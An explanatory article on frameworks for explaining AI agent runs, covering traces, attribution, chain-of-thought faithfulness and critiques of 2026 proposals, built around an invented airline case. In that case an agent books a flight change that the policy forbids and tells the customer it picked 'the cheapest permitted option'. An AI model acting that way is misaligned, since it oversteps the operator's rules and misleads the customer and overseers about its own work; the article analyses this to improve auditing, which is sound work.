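# Standard Frameworks for Explaining the Runs of AI Agents, and the Problem of Faithfulness

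## What does it mean to explain a run of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools and memory, and takes several steps towards a goal. When a model answers a single question, there is only one output to explain. An agent that rebooks a flight looks up the reservation, checks the fare rules, searches for alternatives, calls a booking tool and reports back, and a mistake in checking the fare rules may do no visible harm until the agent books the flight. Explaining the run therefore means accounting for what the agent did at each step, what information it had at the time, and why it took that step and not another.

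### The loop and the software around it

The model only reads and writes text. The *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the model, supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs the loop. On each pass, the scaffold sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model may write out some reasoning before it produces either a message or a *tool call*, which names a function and its arguments. The scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the history and starts the next pass.

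*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test that shows the parts clearly. In its airline version, the agent has thirteen tools, six of which alter a database of flights and reservations. The airline's policy is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. A second language model plays the customer. The scaffold stops the agent after 30 actions. In the main variant the model calls tools directly, but in another it has to write a line of thought before every action.

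The scaffold's contribution to a run can matter as much as the model's. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o is an old model, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports 60.0% for GPT-5 on the airline tasks of the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025). But an explanation that mentions only the model still leaves out a good part of what produced the run.

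### A flight change that goes wrong

In an invented case of the same sort, a customer holds a $240 ticket and asks an airline's agent to move it to later the same day, for at most $100 more. The booking tool returns the fare class "basic economy". The airline's policy, which is in the agent's prompt, forbids any change to a basic economy flight. The agent searches anyway and finds two flights, one at 15:00 for $310 and one at 18:00 for $290. It books the 18:00 flight, which the tool does not block, and tells the customer that it chose "the cheapest permitted option".

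Both flights fit the customer's budget, and the 18:00 is indeed cheaper, at $50 extra rather than $70. But the policy permits neither, so the agent should have declined.

The tool lets the booking through, as tools in the benchmarks also do. The *τ²-Bench* airline policy includes the same rule about basic economy, with a warning to the agent that the booking interface does not check it. Yao and colleagues built some restrictions into the tools (a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error) and left the agent to follow others, much as an employer would with a human clerk.

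The invented rule needs to be stricter than the real one because the real one has gaps. Cao audited the *τ²-Bench* policy and found that it forbids changes to basic economy flights and allows cabin changes on every reservation, but does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 handled this inconsistently. They matched the benchmark's official answer in one of twelve attempts on one affected task and six of twelve on the other. A later revision of the benchmark permitted the workaround in one task and refused it in the other. The policy also does not address cancelling and rebooking. In the invented case, the airline forbids both workarounds, because otherwise nobody could say whether the agent had made an error that needed explaining.

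### Trajectory, trace and explanation

The usual notation for a run is a *trajectory*:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the state at step t, which is everything the next step depends on, both the model's prompt and memory and the outside world, such as the airline's database. The action a_t is the agent's tool call or message at that step, and the observation o_t is what comes back. T is the number of steps (four in the flight run), so s_T is the state in which the run ends.

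| t | Action a_t | Observation o_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the reservation | $240, basic economy |
| 1 | Search for later flights the same day | 15:00 at $310; 18:00 at $290 |
| 2 | Book the 18:00 flight | Booking confirmed |
| 3 | Tell the customer it chose "the cheapest permitted option" | Customer ends the conversation |

The starting state s₀ contains the policy, the customer's request and the old reservation. By s₁, the model's prompt includes the words "basic economy". By s₃, the database has changed as well, and the run ends at s₄.

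In this notation, Yao and colleagues use "state" for the contents of the database, which neither the agent nor the customer can see directly. A tool call deterministically maps the pair (s, a) to a new pair (s′, o). Other writers use "state" for the agent's own picture of the situation, which can differ from the database. For example, an agent may work from an outdated note about a reservation while the database is correct. Anyone who reports a "state error" should specify which state they mean.

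An *execution trace* is the stored record of a trajectory. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) say that a trace typically contains actions, tool calls and their outputs, plus timestamps, call identifiers and other details that depend on the scaffold. They keep only the events that could change what the agent knows, and they assume that the log holds enough to reconstruct the agent's behaviour. That assumption can fail. Suppose the scaffold had cut the policy short to save space before step 2, and had logged only the tool calls. The trace would be identical to that of a run in which the model received the whole rule and booked anyway, even though the two trajectories differ and need different repairs.

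An *explanation* is something that a person or a program makes for a reader, often from the trace. The raw log is a poor substitute because it is long and most of it is irrelevant to any given question. Vineis and colleagues turn the log into a step-by-step report and then into a short narrative because non-technical readers can't do much with the original. One trajectory can leave several traces, depending on who set up the logging, and each trace can support many explanations, good and bad.

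### Who asks, and what they want to know

The customer in the flight case wants to know why the agent picked 18:00 over 15:00, and probably whether the airline will honour the ticket. A developer wants to find the step where the error entered, and so needs to know whether the rule failed to reach the prompt, whether the model had the rule and the fare class but failed to connect them, or whether the real fault is that the booking tool has no check. An auditor, who may look at the run months later, wants to know what authorised the agent to make the change and which record proves it.

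Longer runs raise more questions, such as why the agent used one tool when another would have done, or why it dropped a plan halfway. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, list changes of plan among the open problems of their field. An agent can meet events that it did not plan for, and a useful explanation has to include what changed after it made the plan. If the flight agent had begun with a note to decline the request and then searched for flights, the main thing to explain would be what happened between the note and the search.

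The end result of a run answers few of these questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified or how the agent's memory shaped its decisions. Yao and colleagues score runs by outcome, comparing the final database with the expected one and checking that the agent gave the customer the required information. They concede that an agent can therefore get full marks after skipping a confirmation that the policy demands.

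Wang and colleagues also distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. People often confuse these. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the flight run, the $290 price very likely influenced the booking, but it is not evidence that the ticket could be changed.

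Vineis and colleagues find that existing work on traces mainly helps developers debug and diagnose failures, and does not adequately serve end users, deployers or regulators. Monitoring software can display every event in a run, but Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that reviewers auditing the run must still work out for themselves which actions and checks mattered for a particular conclusion.

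### The methods on offer

Explaining sequences of decisions is an old problem. Planning researchers were justifying plans in the early 1990s, and one of their techniques, the causal link, ties each action to the later step that needs its effect. According to Baier and colleagues, the modern field of explainable AI then developed around a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and concentrated on systems that make one decision at a time, such as image and text classifiers. Its best-known tools reflect that focus on single decisions.

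*Attribution* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results; the weights of the simple model are the explanation. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let F be the set of features and v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is

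φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The score for feature i is the weighted average change in the model's output when i is added to each possible group of the other features. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Applied to the booking at step 2, such a method might give "$290" a high score and "basic economy" a score near zero. That would give the developer a useful clue, but it would not explain the run. Baier and colleagues note that attribution can identify the features behind one action without clarifying how the action serves the agent's longer-term goal or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

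A second family of methods examines *model internals*, the numbers (activations) that a network computes between input and output. Researchers train small classifiers, or probes, to test whether the activations encode a given fact, and they trace which components of the network work together to produce a behaviour. Because a network may encode a fact without using it, they can also alter the activations and check whether the output changes. In the flight case, someone with access to the model could probe for "this ticket cannot be changed" at the moment of booking. If the probe found it, they could then strengthen that signal and see whether the agent still books. These methods examine the model's computation about as directly as anyone can, but they cover one output at a time, while the flight run contains four, with a scaffold and a database in between.

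The most readable material is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Suppose the flight agent had written, just before step 2, "Both flights are within budget and the later one is cheaper, so book it." This text goes into the history, and the model's next output depends on it. But the model may not write down everything that affects its choice. This note omits the fare class, and a reader can't tell from it whether the fare class affected the choice. Vineis and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work about an "illusion of explainability," in which readers who see the reasoning text may believe they understand the agent when they have only seen more of its output.

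### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader and *faithful* if it matches what happened. "The cheapest permitted option" is highly plausible because it is short, it sounds like something a competent clerk would say, and the customer cannot know that "permitted" is false.

Faithfulness comes in a weaker and a stronger form. *Trace faithfulness* is agreement with what the execution trace records, and anyone who has the trace and the policy can check the agent's phrase against them. "Cheapest" passes this check because $290 is less than $310, but "permitted" fails because the booking tool had returned "basic economy" at step 0. *Causal faithfulness* is agreement with what actually made the agent act, which the trace alone can't establish. The agent may have used "permitted" to mean only "within the customer's $100". The fare class may have had no effect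 on the model's output, and the phrase may be customer-service boilerplate. Or the model may have represented the rule internally, and the customer's request outweighed it. All three explanations fit the same four rows of the table, but they call for different repairs and predict different results if someone changed the fare class or the budget and ran the agent again.

The faithfulness of an explanation also does not depend on whether the agent did well. Vineis and colleagues state explicitly that their explanations do not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct. For example, "The agent booked the 18:00 flight although the fare class was basic economy and the policy forbids changing such tickets" is a trace-faithful explanation of a failed run, and it is far more useful to the airline than the agent's own account.

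### Where the call for a standard came from

In February 2026, researchers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, published the first version of a comparison between attribution scores and diagnosis from execution traces. Their experiments favoured traces for finding out why a particular run had failed. They still saw it as an open problem how to formalise faithfulness and how to align the score tables from one approach with the annotated traces from the other. They called for standardised frameworks for explaining whole trajectories and stronger ways of verifying the results.

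In the flight case, one team could give the airline a table of SHAP scores for the booking, and another could give it an annotated log. The airline would have no agreed way to tell whether either explanation was faithful or whether the two contradicted each other.

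## Why do explanations of single predictions not carry over to whole runs?

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) at the Vector Institute ran experiments to find out which kind of explanation helps more when an agent fails. They first applied attribution to ordinary text classifiers. They then had a language model mark the execution traces of two agents, and finally simplified some of those runs so that they could apply SHAP to them. They concluded that traces help more, which is probably right, but the experiments support this much less than the headline numbers suggest.

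### Attribution on job postings

The classifiers sorted online job postings into IT and non-IT. One was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights, and the other was a small neural network. The SHAP scores looked sensible. "Software" pushed a posting towards IT and "accounting" pushed it away, while "development", which appears in both kinds of posting, scored near zero.

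Chaduvula and colleagues then altered the postings slightly and checked whether the most important words kept their order. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the change in rank of word i, and there are n words with no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The logistic regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61, so even for single predictions the stability of an attribution depends a good deal on the model. A stable method can still be unfaithful, since one that always ranked the same irrelevant words first would score 1. The agent experiments have no comparable stability score because the judge marked each trace only once.

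Attribution suits a job posting because all the words are there from the start and the output depends on nothing else. In the flight run from the previous section, the price of $290 was an input to the booking only because the agent had searched for flights one step earlier. A score for "$290" at the booking step does not show that the search was already a mistake.

Chaduvula and colleagues argue that attribution at single steps can be informative if it comes with the actions open to the agent, the state that conditioned its choice, and a way to combine the scores from separate steps into an account of the run. SHAP's own rule doesn't cover how one step's output becomes the next step's input.

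### Six rubrics and two ratios

In the agent experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, and GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which require browsing the web to gather information. GPT-5 then judged each trace yes or no on each of six rubrics, without seeing the score or the correct answer. It did this through Docent, a tool for searching agent transcripts with a language model.

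The two summary statistics follow *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which also supplied the software that ran the agents and recorded the traces. A *flag* means the judge found a violation.

prevalence ratio = P(flag | failure) / P(flag | success)

relative success rate = P(success | flag) / P(success | no flag)

A prevalence ratio above 1 means that the violation is more common in failed runs. A relative success rate below 1 means that runs with the violation succeed less often than runs without it.

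The strongest result on the airline tasks was for state tracking, meaning whether the agent kept a consistent picture of the situation across steps. The judge flagged state-tracking violations in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a prevalence ratio of 2.7. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time and runs without it 73.5%, a relative success rate of 0.51. The abstract describes this as a violation that "reduces success probability by 49%", but the absolute difference is 36 percentage points, and "reduces" implies causation when the result is only a correlation.

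The published rates are fractions of small whole numbers, so the counts behind them are easy to recover:

| Rubric (airline tasks) | Flagged failures, of 19 | Flagged successes, of 31 | Prevalence ratio | Relative success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 10 | 6 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
| Plan adherence | 4 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Intent alignment (actions fit the goal) | 12 | 13 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
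| Error awareness and recovery | 13 | 21 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Tool choice | 5 | 9 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Tool correctness (valid calls) | 6 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.24 |

The 0.51 does not corroborate the 2.7, because both statistics come from the same four counts and express the same finding in opposite directions.

An error can be visible in a trace and still have little to do with how the run ended. In the bottom row, runs with faulty tool calls even succeeded more often. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the rubric picks up minor slips that agents recover from, perhaps while attempting something more complicated. Kapoor and colleagues saw something similar on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where the judge flagged tool errors in 98% of failures and 100% of successes.

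### How much weight the counts can bear

The figures in all six rows are consistent with 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's performance table gives 22 failures and 28 successes, or 56% accuracy. The public leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* lists the same 56% for o4-mini, from one run of the benchmark. The accuracy may have come from the leaderboard and the rubric marks from a different run, but this is a guess. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, the state-tracking ratio would be between 2.1 and 5.5, depending on how many of the three had the flag, so the direction of the finding would not change.

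Chance is a bigger worry. With 10 of 19 against 6 of 31, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.2 to 6.3. If flags and outcomes were unrelated, a split at least this lopsided would arise about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03). That would pass the usual 0.05 threshold if the study had tested only state tracking. But the study compared twelve pairs of rubric and benchmark, and the usual, rather strict correction for twelve comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.004. The state-tracking result misses that threshold, so it is only a decent lead.

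The AssistantBench results are weaker still, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. (The paper puts 17.39% accuracy next to those two successes, although two of 33 is 6%. The leaderboard's page *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* also has 17.39%. AssistantBench gives partial credit, so the percentage is probably an average score and the two successes are the runs that cleared some cut-off. Kapoor and colleagues put theirs at 0.75.)

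Only two of the 33 runs succeeded, so the share of successes with a given flag can only be 0, a half or 1. The judge flagged poor tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, which makes the prevalence ratio infinite, and Chaduvula and colleagues call such violations "hard blockers". But if 15 of the 33 runs were flagged at random, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged. The ratio for plan adherence is also infinite, but it rests on one flagged failure, and a run picked at random would be a failure 31 times out of 33.

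The outcome labels can also be wrong. On airline tasks where the right response is to refuse, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks. The leaderboard's maintainers now also offer a cleaned version, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. The other 24 had faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, or a key that requires the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it, so an agent that obeys the policy is marked as failing.

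In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the airline logs and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused frontier agents' performance to be understated by nearly 50% when success required passing all five attempts. Chaduvula and colleagues used all 50 tasks, including the flawed ones, so their comparison of failed and successful runs is partly a comparison of flawed and sound tasks.

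### What a correlation leaves open

Even if the association between state tracking and failure is real, it doesn't show that losing track causes the failure. A hard task, with several passengers and a long policy to apply, could make an agent lose track and also make it fail for an unrelated reason. The judge could have worked out from the conversation that a run was going badly and marked it down, even without seeing the score. Finally, the airline benchmark defines success by the state of a database, so a broad complaint that the agent mishandled state comes close to restating that the run failed.

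That last problem can produce impressive numbers. Kapoor and colleagues analyzed 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and flagged "environmental barriers" in 56% of AssistantBench failures and 2% of successes, a ratio of 24.5. But for AssistantBench they defined a barrier as a crash that left the run without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed. The figure is still useful for knowing how often browsers crash. It also points to a gap in the Vector Institute rubrics. All six describe the agent's conduct, so a crashed browser has no category of its own.

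Kapoor and colleagues say that to show an observed failure caused the bad outcome, you would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at that point, correct the error and replay the rest of the run. They lacked the resources to do this.

Task difficulty is easier to deal with, because one can compare runs of the same task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) generated 50 runs per task for each of three models on three benchmarks, and dropped tasks where the runs in an initial sample of ten all succeeded or all failed. They turned every action and observation into a vector with an off-the-shelf text encoder, and trained simple classifiers to tell successful runs from failed ones. The best classifier for each combination of model and benchmark scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on held-out runs. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random successful run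 above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Traces evidently contain a lot of information about outcomes, and nobody has to pick six features in advance to use it. But predicting an outcome well does not explain it. In eight of the nine combinations, a method that ignored the order of the steps did best, yet order almost certainly matters to *why* a run failed. An agent that checks the fare rules after booking has done something quite different from one that checks them before.

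### Was it a fair test of attribution?

To compare the two approaches directly, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features, one per rubric. They fitted a logistic regression to predict success from these features, then applied SHAP to it. Intent alignment, state tracking and tool correctness were the most influential features. They found that SHAP could identify which features tended to accompany success across the 50 runs, but not which constraint the agent had violated in a particular failed run.

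The trouble is that SHAP was explaining the regression. The regression never booked a flight, and o4-mini, which did, is nowhere in the calculation. For a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, the score of rubric r in a given run reduces to

φᵣ = wᵣ (fᵣ − f̄ᵣ)

Here wᵣ is the regression's weight for the rubric, fᵣ is 1 if the judge flagged the run and 0 if not, and f̄ᵣ is the share of all runs with the flag. The judge flagged state tracking in 16 of 50 runs, so f̄ᵣ is 0.32. Every flagged run therefore gets 0.68wᵣ and every other run gets −0.32wᵣ, so a run where the agent lost track of a passenger's name at the second step gets the same score as one where it forgot the fare class at the tenth.

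The experiment shows only that a summary of a trace contains less information than the trace. The six features left out the order of events, the tool calls and their arguments, so no attribution method could have recovered the difference from them, whereas the judge had read the whole trace. In addition, SHAP received the rubric labels as inputs, while the trace-based method presented the same labels as its findings.

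Even the ranking of features needs care. Chaduvula and colleagues rank by the average absolute score, which for such a model equals 2f̄ᵣ(1 − f̄ᵣ)|wᵣ|, so a fatal but rare violation will rank low. Absolute values also drop the sign. The paper describes violations of the top three rubrics as tending to push the prediction towards failure, yet runs flagged for tool correctness succeeded more often (70%) than runs without the flag (57%). Both can be true, since a regression holds the other five features constant, but with 50 runs and six overlapping features the weights are unlikely to be very stable.

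The test of the rubrics was not demanding either. Each label covers a whole run, so it identifies the type of fault but not the step where it occurred. The paper acknowledges that its labels are coarse, come from a judge that may be subjective, and support mainly correlational conclusions.

A fairer test would apply attribution to the agent's own actions. Researchers could plant a known fault, for instance by deleting the basic-economy rule from the prompt in some runs and changing the fare class in the tool's output in others. They could then compare how often developers find the right fault using scores over the parts of the prompt and using a marked trace. Attribution might well do badly, especially where the cause is something missing from the prompt, because missing text can't receive a score.

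### Older answers from reinforcement learning and planning

Researchers faced the same difficulty before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a program uses the rewards it collects to learn a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. According to Baier and colleagues, much of the early work tried to make policies readable. Huber, Schiller and André (2019) borrowed attribution from single-prediction systems, Hayes and Shah (2017) summarised policies as symbolic rules, and Amir and Amir (2018) showed what a policy does in a few selected states.

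Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, can explain whole runs as well as single actions if one changes the payoff v(S). For one action, v(S) is the probability that the policy picks it when it sees only the features in S. For a whole run, v(S) can be the total reward the policy collects when it sees only those features throughout. This second payoff measures consequences, and it also applies to language-model agents. Yao and colleagues in effect measured a difference in this payoff when they deleted the airline policy and found that GPT-4o's success rate fell.

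Explaining a whole run by testing every subset of its inputs is expensive. Dividing the flight agent's inputs into ten items, such as the policy's sections, the customer's messages and the stored notes, gives 1,024 possible subsets. Running each subset five times to average out randomness takes 5,120 runs. The leaderboard lists $11.36 for o4-mini's 50 airline tasks, or about 23 cents a run, so explaining one flight change would cost roughly $1,160. Testing only a sample of the subsets costs less but loses some precision.

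Attribution to training trajectories traces a policy's action to the episodes the policy learned from. One removes a group of episodes, retrains the policy and checks whether the action changes. This is feasible for a small policy with a log of past episodes. It is hard to apply to an airline's agent, because the airline usually can't retrain the model and doesn't know what was in its training data. But the airline can run a similar test on the agent's memory, by removing a note from an earlier conversation and running the agent again.

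Planning systems have an explicit model of what each action requires and changes, so they can derive causal links directly from it. In the flight run, a trace can provide a rough equivalent, because it records that the search returned the flight the agent later booked. The trace shows that the information was available, but not that the model relied on it.

Another planning method, *model reconciliation*, looks for what the user misunderstands about the task and corrects it. It suits the airline's customer, for whom "Your ticket is basic economy, which can't be changed" would have been a better answer than any account of how the agent compared prices.

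*Contrastive explanations* answer the question "why this and not that?" by comparing the plan with a counterfactual one, as Cashmore and colleagues did in 2019. If a user asks why a planner did not choose the 15:00 flight, the planner can compute the best plan that includes it and report that this plan costs $20 more. Baier and colleagues argue that, in principle, each method in their survey applies outside the subfield it came from, and customers ask language-model agents such questions too. But these agents may not have an explicit model of their actions from which to compute the alternative. The airline could force the 15:00 booking in a test environment and let the run continue. It would find a fare $20 higher and the same rule broken, but it still wouldn't know whether the price made the agent pick 18:00.

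## What shared formats for explanations have been proposed?

Researchers proposed many shared formats in 2026, including two versions of a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a step-by-step structured report, and a short list of checkable claims. The airline could ask both of its teams to use one of these instead of trying to compare SHAP scores with annotated logs. Only some of the formats would help a reader notice the overlooked fare class in the flight run, and usually only if somebody had included the fare rule beforehand.

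### A packet with three parts

Chaduvula and colleagues define their packet as an explanation artifact, the evidence and context behind it, and verification signals that indicate how far to trust it. They intend the packet to work with any explanation method, and give one example for a classifier and one for an agent.

| Part | Job-posting classifier | Airline booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | SHAP or LIME scores | Execution trace that links reasoning to actions |
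| Evidence and context | The posting, the predicted label, the model's confidence | Customer's request, observations, tool arguments and results, retrieved evidence, changes to memory or plan |
| Verification signals | Whether the top words keep their rank when the posting changes slightly | Rubric flags, and whether a replay is consistent with the original run |

The verification signals in the two columns test different things. Unstable word rankings are a reason to distrust the SHAP scores, so that signal tests the explanation. A rubric flag is about the agent's conduct. If a judge flags that the flight agent lost track of the fare class, the airline learns something about the run, but not whether the accompanying account is accurate. A replay could come closer to testing the account, but Chaduvula and colleagues report no replay results.

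The format is also very loose. For an agent, the artifact can be the execution trace itself, which is what most readers needed help understanding. The context listed for the airline agent does not include the airline's policy. Two teams could both follow the format and still give the airline documents it can't compare.

### The survey's six-part packet

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares four authors with the paper above, specifies a packet of the same name in much more detail. The right-hand column below shows this packet filled in for the flight run, assuming the airline's software records everything it should.

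| Part | Contents | Flight run |
|---|---|---|
| Plan summary | Main decision points and rejected alternatives | Look up, search, book, confirm; rejected the 15:00 flight at $310 |
| Evidence references | Identifiers and hashes of sources | Hashes of the reservation and the search results |
| Tool traces | Inputs, outputs and errors | Lookup returned $240 and "basic economy"; search returned two flights; booking succeeded |
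| Policy and fairness differences | Guardrails that fired, disparities between groups | No guardrail fired; one run gives no disparity |
| Signatures and timestamps | Agent's and operator's signatures | Both present |
| Resource use | Energy, carbon emissions, number of steps | Four steps and an energy estimate |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. A *signature* shows that someone holding a particular cryptographic key signed the packet.

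The words "basic economy" appear in this packet's tool traces, so a reader who knows the fare rules and reads that far will find the mistake. But someone who turns to the policy row first will see that no guardrail fired (the booking tool has none for this rule) and may well stop there. The survey's own sample packet has a similar gap. Its policy and fairness field contains two fairness figures (0.02 for a gender proxy and 0.01 for an age proxy) but no policy rule.

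The plan summary is also a problem because the flight agent never wrote a plan. Someone would have to reconstruct one from the log or ask the agent for it afterwards. The 15:00 flight was in the search results, but the trace does not show that the agent considered and rejected it. The most important alternative, declining the request, would probably not be listed.

### The release gate

Raza and colleagues attach a gate to their packet, which decides whether a decision may go out. Their pseudo-code has five steps:

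1. The gate assembles the packet from the run's traces, using a list of required fields that the designers set before deployment.
2. It fails the decision if the packet has no valid signature or if the hashes do not match the traces.
3. It computes a score for plan–trace agreement, and fails the decision if the score is below a threshold τ (a number here, not the trajectory).
4. It computes a parity difference, meaning a gap in treatment between groups of people, and fails the decision if the gap is larger than a tolerance ε.
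5. If the decision has passed every test, the gate logs the packet and releases the two together.

After a failure, the gate flags the decision, notifies a human and rolls the decision back.

Step 2 uses ordinary cryptography, which can show that nobody altered the records but not that they are a good explanation. Step 3 is the only step that compares what the agent planned with what it did, but the survey gives no formula for plan–trace agreement, no value for τ and no method for choosing one. A table in the survey cites a source for the measure, but that paper is about how many visual tokens a vision-language model needs, so the citation is presumably an error. The survey leaves benchmarks for plan–trace agreement to future work.

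The choice of formula matters a lot. One obvious candidate is

agreement = (executed actions that appear in the plan) / (all executed actions)

Suppose the flight agent had planned to look up the reservation, search for flights, book the cheapest and confirm it. It did all four, so it scores 4/4 = 1. A better agent starts with the same plan, looks up the reservation, reads "basic economy", and declines. Only one of its two actions was in the plan, so it scores 1/2 = 0.5. With any τ above 0.5, step 3 would allow the forbidden booking and block the correct refusal.

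A more refined formula could give credit for justified changes of plan, but someone would still have to judge which changes were justified, and the airline wanted the explanation largely to make that judgment.

Step 4 has a more basic problem, which is that the gate computes parity from the traces of a single decision. Parity compares rates, such as how often the agent grants changes to men and to women, and the flight run has only one customer, so there are no rates to compare. The airline could use its past runs, or repeat this run with a different name on the booking, but the survey doesn't specify either approach. It also doesn't say how to set ε.

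According to the survey's text, the gate checks completeness, but the pseudo-code has no step that fails a packet for an empty field or compares the agent's actions with the policy. If the gate used the simple formula above and past runs were within the parity tolerance, it would release the flight decision with a valid signature.

It would also do so late, because the packet comes at the end of the run, after the booking. An airline can usually cancel a booking it has just made, but if an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, that may be impossible to undo.

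Raza and colleagues do write out one consistency check, for an agent that answers research questions. If D_cite is the set of documents that the answer cites and D_ret the set that the agent retrieved, the score is

|D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max{1, |D_cite|}

A score of 1 means the agent retrieved everything it cites, so an invented reference would lower the score. An agent that retrieves a document and then misreports it would still score 1.

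### Beliefs and memory drop out

The survey lists seven kinds of thing that a transparent agent should expose: its goal G, beliefs B, plans P, memory and state S, tool inputs and outputs T, policies Π, and outcomes O. Its stated principle is that anything which can influence an agent's later behaviour should be observable to the people who need it. But when Raza and colleagues write the packet as a tuple, two of the seven are missing:

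C = ⟨G, B, P, S, T, Π, O⟩

MEP = ⟨G, P, T, Π, O⟩

The survey's sample packet has no field for memory, which contradicts the survey's requirement elsewhere that the packet include retrieval references, memory access patterns and snapshots of state.

This could easily matter in practice. Suppose the flight agent had a note from an earlier conversation that this customer always buys flexible tickets. The note would be the most useful item in the explanation, but a packet built on the five-part tuple would leave it out.

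*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, keeps a manifest of the candidate items for the prompt in each call to the model. The manifest records whether the software included each item, the reason (for instance, that the item exceeded the token budget), and whether the item was shortened. A reader could then see both the stale note and a fare policy that the scaffold had cut short.

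Raza and colleagues state that their framework is conceptual and that they have not tested it in a user study or a deployment. They suggest an experiment that gives people either packets, raw traces or only the agent's outputs, and measures how well each group understands the run and how fast it diagnoses a fault. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for the packet rests on the argument that its fields are the right ones.

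### A report on each requirement

Vineis and colleagues organise their structured report around what the user asked for. Software first splits the goal into *requirements*, each small enough to check separately. A requirement can be content the answer must include or a constraint it must meet, such as a format. For each step of the run, the report records whether the agent acted as if each requirement were settled, and whether anything in the trace supports treating it as settled.

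The full report is

X(τ) = (G, {(a_t, O_t, Σ_t, δ_t, Γ_t)} for t = 0 … T)

where τ and a_t are the trajectory and its actions, as before, and G is the goal. O_t is the set of observations at step t. Σ_t is the status of every requirement, δ_t lists what changes in that status between this step and the next, and Γ_t records mismatches between the agent's behaviour and the evidence.

Each requirement r has three entries in Σ_t, and each entry is either "open" or "satisfied":

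- The *behavioural commitment* β_t(r) comes from the agent's next action: β_t(r) = f(a_{t+1}, r). If the agent goes on to book a flight, it is treating the choice of flight as settled, whatever it has written.
- *Internal evidence* comes from text that the agent produced, such as a reflection or the arguments of a tool call.
- *External evidence* comes from the environment, such as the output of a tool.

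An entry can be "satisfied" only if it points to a specific item in the trace. A language model proposes the entries and their pointers. Ordinary code then throws out any entry whose pointer is missing or leads to the wrong kind of item, and assigns one of eight labels:

| Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
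| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

Vineis and colleagues count the top four labels as agreement between behaviour and evidence and the bottom four as mismatches. For example, if the search had returned a suitable flight but the flight agent had kept searching, the label would be "missed external evidence". A second call to a language model turns the finished report into a narrative, which may refer only to items in the report.

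Inferring commitments from actions is a good idea because it doesn't depend on the agent's description of itself. In tests on question-answering runs, the reports also matched human annotations far better than reports a model wrote in a single pass.

For the flight run, the report just before the booking looks like this:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Commitment | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
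| Flight leaves later the same day | Customer | Satisfied | Search result: 18:00 | Externally grounded |
| At most $100 more | Customer | Satisfied | $240 and $290 in tool outputs | Externally grounded |
| Policy permits the change | Airline's prompt | Satisfied | None | Ungrounded |

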